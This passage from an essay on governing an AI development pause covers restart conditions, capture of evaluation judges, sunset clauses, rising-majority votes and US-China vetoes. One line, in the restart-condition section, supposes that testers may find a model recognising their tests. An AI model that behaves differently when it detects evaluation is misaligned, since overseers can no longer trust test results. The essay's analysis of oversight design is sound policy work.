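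Antra also asks who would bet on a pause if there were a 50% chance of bad regulation that did lasting damage. The answer depends on the danger without a pause, which means that much of the disagreement about abuse is a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. In the simple model used earlier, a three-year pause raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 71%. If an abused pause lowered that chance to 40% instead, a pause would be worth trying as long as the chance of running it well was above 32%. Someone who thinks the chance of a good outcome is already 90% might expect a good pause to raise it to 93% and an abused one to lower it to 70%. For that person, the chance of running the pause well would have to be above 87%.

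To limit changes to the restart condition during an application, an agreement could fix the condition on the day the developer applies. Judges could tighten it for later applicants, but would have to publish the evidence that changed their minds. Any judge who voted to refuse a restart would also have to state what evidence would change their vote, and failing to name any would be a clear warning that the judge might refuse regardless of the evidence. The agreement would need an exception, because testers might discover during an application that the model recognises their tests. A second panel could decide within 30 days whether such a discovery justified changing the condition immediately.

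### Developers who capture the judges

Developers can influence judges by funding them, offering them jobs, or controlling the access they need. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that this has already begun. It reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties do not show that anyone has changed a finding, but they do show how small the field is. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes METR as having a "monopoly on trust".

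Companies can also meet a rule's formal requirements without serving its purpose. Mowshowitz writes that he does not know how to specify a risk report that would be hard to game. He also says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a Californian law, in addition to its own policy. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to comparing embedded evaluators to bank examiners, because bank examiners are backed by serious government penalties.

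Even real penalties may not be enough. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA, which Carlsmith and Amodei both cite as a model, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work.

The seven-member panel suggested earlier, in which five members must agree to a restart, shows how much even slight capture matters. Impartial members have the same 20% error rates as before.

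| Panel | Unsafe restart approved | Safe restart refused |
|---|---|---|
| Seven impartial judges | 0.5% | 15% |
| Five impartial, two who always approve | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Five impartial, two who always refuse | 0.03% | 67% |

Two judges captured by developers make an unsafe approval about 12 times as likely, and two committed opponents of AI block most safe restarts. A third opponent would block all of them, but developers would need five captured judges to guarantee approval. The five-vote rule therefore protects better against developers than against opponents of AI. This is defensible when restarting too early is the worse error, but it gives anyone who wants the pause to last a reason to try to influence appointments.

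A random draw would make the panel harder to pack. ChinaTalk raises the idea of jury duty for AI researchers. If 10% of a large pool were committed opponents, the chance that three or more sat on a randomly drawn panel of seven would be 2.6%. The public levy could pay the judges, and the law could bar them from working for a developer for several years after they serve. But rules like these would shrink an already small pool.

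### What emergency powers show about expiry dates

An expiry date does little to stop a government from holding on to a power if the official who has that power can renew it alone, as US emergency law shows. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency gains access to special powers, and the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice. Presidents of both parties have kept the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 in force for more than 45 years, and dozens of others also remain in force. Many of these emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions that Congress supports, so the repeated renewals are not all evidence of abuse.

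As a check on the president, the Act requires each house of Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but members largely ignored this duty until 2019. Originally the two houses could end an emergency without the president's agreement. After the Supreme Court struck down such provisions in 1983, Congress changed the procedure to one that a president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House of Representatives fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress did end the Covid emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

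Temporary laws that only a legislature can renew have a more mixed record. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and renewed the other two several times until they lapsed in 2020. Britain passed a "temporary" terrorism law in 1974, and kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent one in 2000. In Canada, two anti-terrorism powers lapsed in 2007 after opposition parties outvoted a minority government, though Parliament restored them in 2013. Expiry dates seem to work best when the people voting on renewal are politically independent of those using the power.

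Legal scholars disagree about whether such sunset clauses are worthwhile. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that they let legislators correct a law as they learn more, which is valuable when they first act under great uncertainty. Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) replies that temporary tax laws give politicians regular chances to collect money from the groups that want them renewed. Reviews also take a lot of work, and Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that about a third of the American states with general sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. Gersen's and Kysar's arguments both apply to AI, because legislators face great uncertainty and a wealthy lobby.

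### Rising majorities

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger kind of expiry in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a terrorist attack, a president could declare an emergency for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend it for two or three months, but the next two-month extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for each later one.

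These are the votes that Ackerman's scale would require to extend an AI pause in a legislature with 200 members, if everyone votes.

| Extension | Votes needed | Members who can end the pause |
|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 100 |
| Second | 120 | 81 |
| Third | 140 | 61 |
| Fourth and later | 160 | 41 |

Suppose that 90 members want to stop AI permanently, 40 always oppose the pause, and 70 follow the evidence. While the evidence of danger is strong, 160 members support the pause and can extend it indefinitely. If half of the 70 are no longer convinced, support falls to 125, and the pause lapses at the third extension. If all 70 think the danger has passed, it lapses at the next vote. The 90 who want a permanent stop cannot extend the pause on their own. Under a simple majority rule, they would need only 11 of the 70 to join them.

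The same scale makes the pause easier for developers to end. To block the first extension, they must win over 60 members in addition to the 40 who already agree with them, but by the fourth they need only one more. If that member changes sides in return for a data centre in their district, the pause ends even if the danger is still great and 159 members vote to extend it.

Ackerman's intervals are also too short for AI. The required majority would reach 80% after just over six months, when safety research might have barely started. If the first year needed no vote and each extension lasted a year, continuing the pause would require an 80% majority from the start of its fifth year, which roughly matches the few years that many researchers think a pause could last. The law would also have to stop a government from letting a pause lapse and declaring a new one the next day by simple majority.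 It could do this by keeping the higher requirement for two years after a lapse, unless a new and serious incident had occurred.

#### When each side has a veto

The scale doesn't work between two countries. Any requirement above half means both must agree to every extension, including the first, so a country that wants to restart can refuse.

Each country could instead require a rising majority in its own legislature before agreeing to an extension. This would constrain America far more than China, because the Communist Party could count on almost every vote in the National People's Congress, while an American president might struggle to find 60% of the Senate. China could then rely on the US Congress to end a pause that China disliked, or America could use the difficulty of getting votes to demand concessions.

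Shortening each successive extension would suit two countries better. Either could extend the pause by itself, first for six months, then for three, then for six weeks, with each extension half as long as the last, so the extensions would always total less than 12 months. A worried country would have time to present new evidence but could not turn its veto into a permanent ban. The drawback is that the danger might be just as great when the year was over. The two countries would then have to agree on a longer extension, or the worried one would have to offer something in return for one.

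### Using the safeguards together

An agreement could divide power over a pause among separate bodies. The executive could stop training within a day but only for a month, technical judges would decide whether a restart is safe, and the legislature would vote on extensions. State projects would follow the same rules as companies, the technical judges would publish their reasons, courts could review decisions, and every halt would expire unless the legislature extended it.

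Capturing several bodies is harder than capturing one, but how much this helps depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose developers have a 10% chance of capturing each of two bodies. If either body can end the pause, developers need only one, and the chance that they capture at least one is 19%. If both must agree to end it, the chance that developers capture both is 1%. For opponents of AI who want to prolong the pause, with the same chance of capturing each body, the figures are 1% if either body can end it and 19% if both must agree. Requiring more bodies to approve a restart therefore protects against developers but makes the pause more likely to drift on. Approval from either body might be enough for small, contained steps, but the most dangerous steps should need approval from both.

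Applying the same rules to state projects conflicts with military secrecy, and publishing the reasons for a decision can conflict with safety. Rivals could learn how to build a model from a full explanation of why it failed, and its developer could learn how to pass the test without fixing the problem. Judges could publish the decision and their reasoning immediately, give the technical evidence to reviewers with security clearance, and release the rest after a few years. Outsiders could not check everything until then, so a captured panel could use the secrecy to conceal abuse.

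The 2010 drilling moratorium is an encouraging precedent for court review, because the Interior Department justified its second version better after losing in court. But a three-week gap like the one between the two versions could matter more in AI, because a developer could resume a large training run within days. To avoid such a gap, courts could leave a halt in place during an appeal and decide the appeal within a month. Under an agreement between the United States and China, a judge in one country could not bind the other, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Court review would therefore restrain the American government much more than the Chinese one.

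Expiry creates the hardest conflict. It limits officials who want to keep their powers, but it also lets a developer that wants an early restart withhold test results, file appeals or lobby for delay until the judges run out of time. An agreement could stop the clock while a party withholds evidence, but people can abuse that power too. In March 2025, the US House of Representatives adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as days under the National Emergencies Act, which spared its members a vote on the emergency behind new tariffs. Only the judges or a court should therefore be able to stop the clock, for perhaps three months at most per application.

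Different expiry dates for different powers would reduce the conflict. The power to search offices or scan people's conversations could end after a few months unless a larger majority voted to renew it each time, since officials could most easily turn this power against the public. If the compute cap rose by only one step when it expired, as suggested earlier, a developer would gain much less by waiting for it to expire. A chip register with no expiry date would need a law barring officials from using it for anything except tracking hardware.
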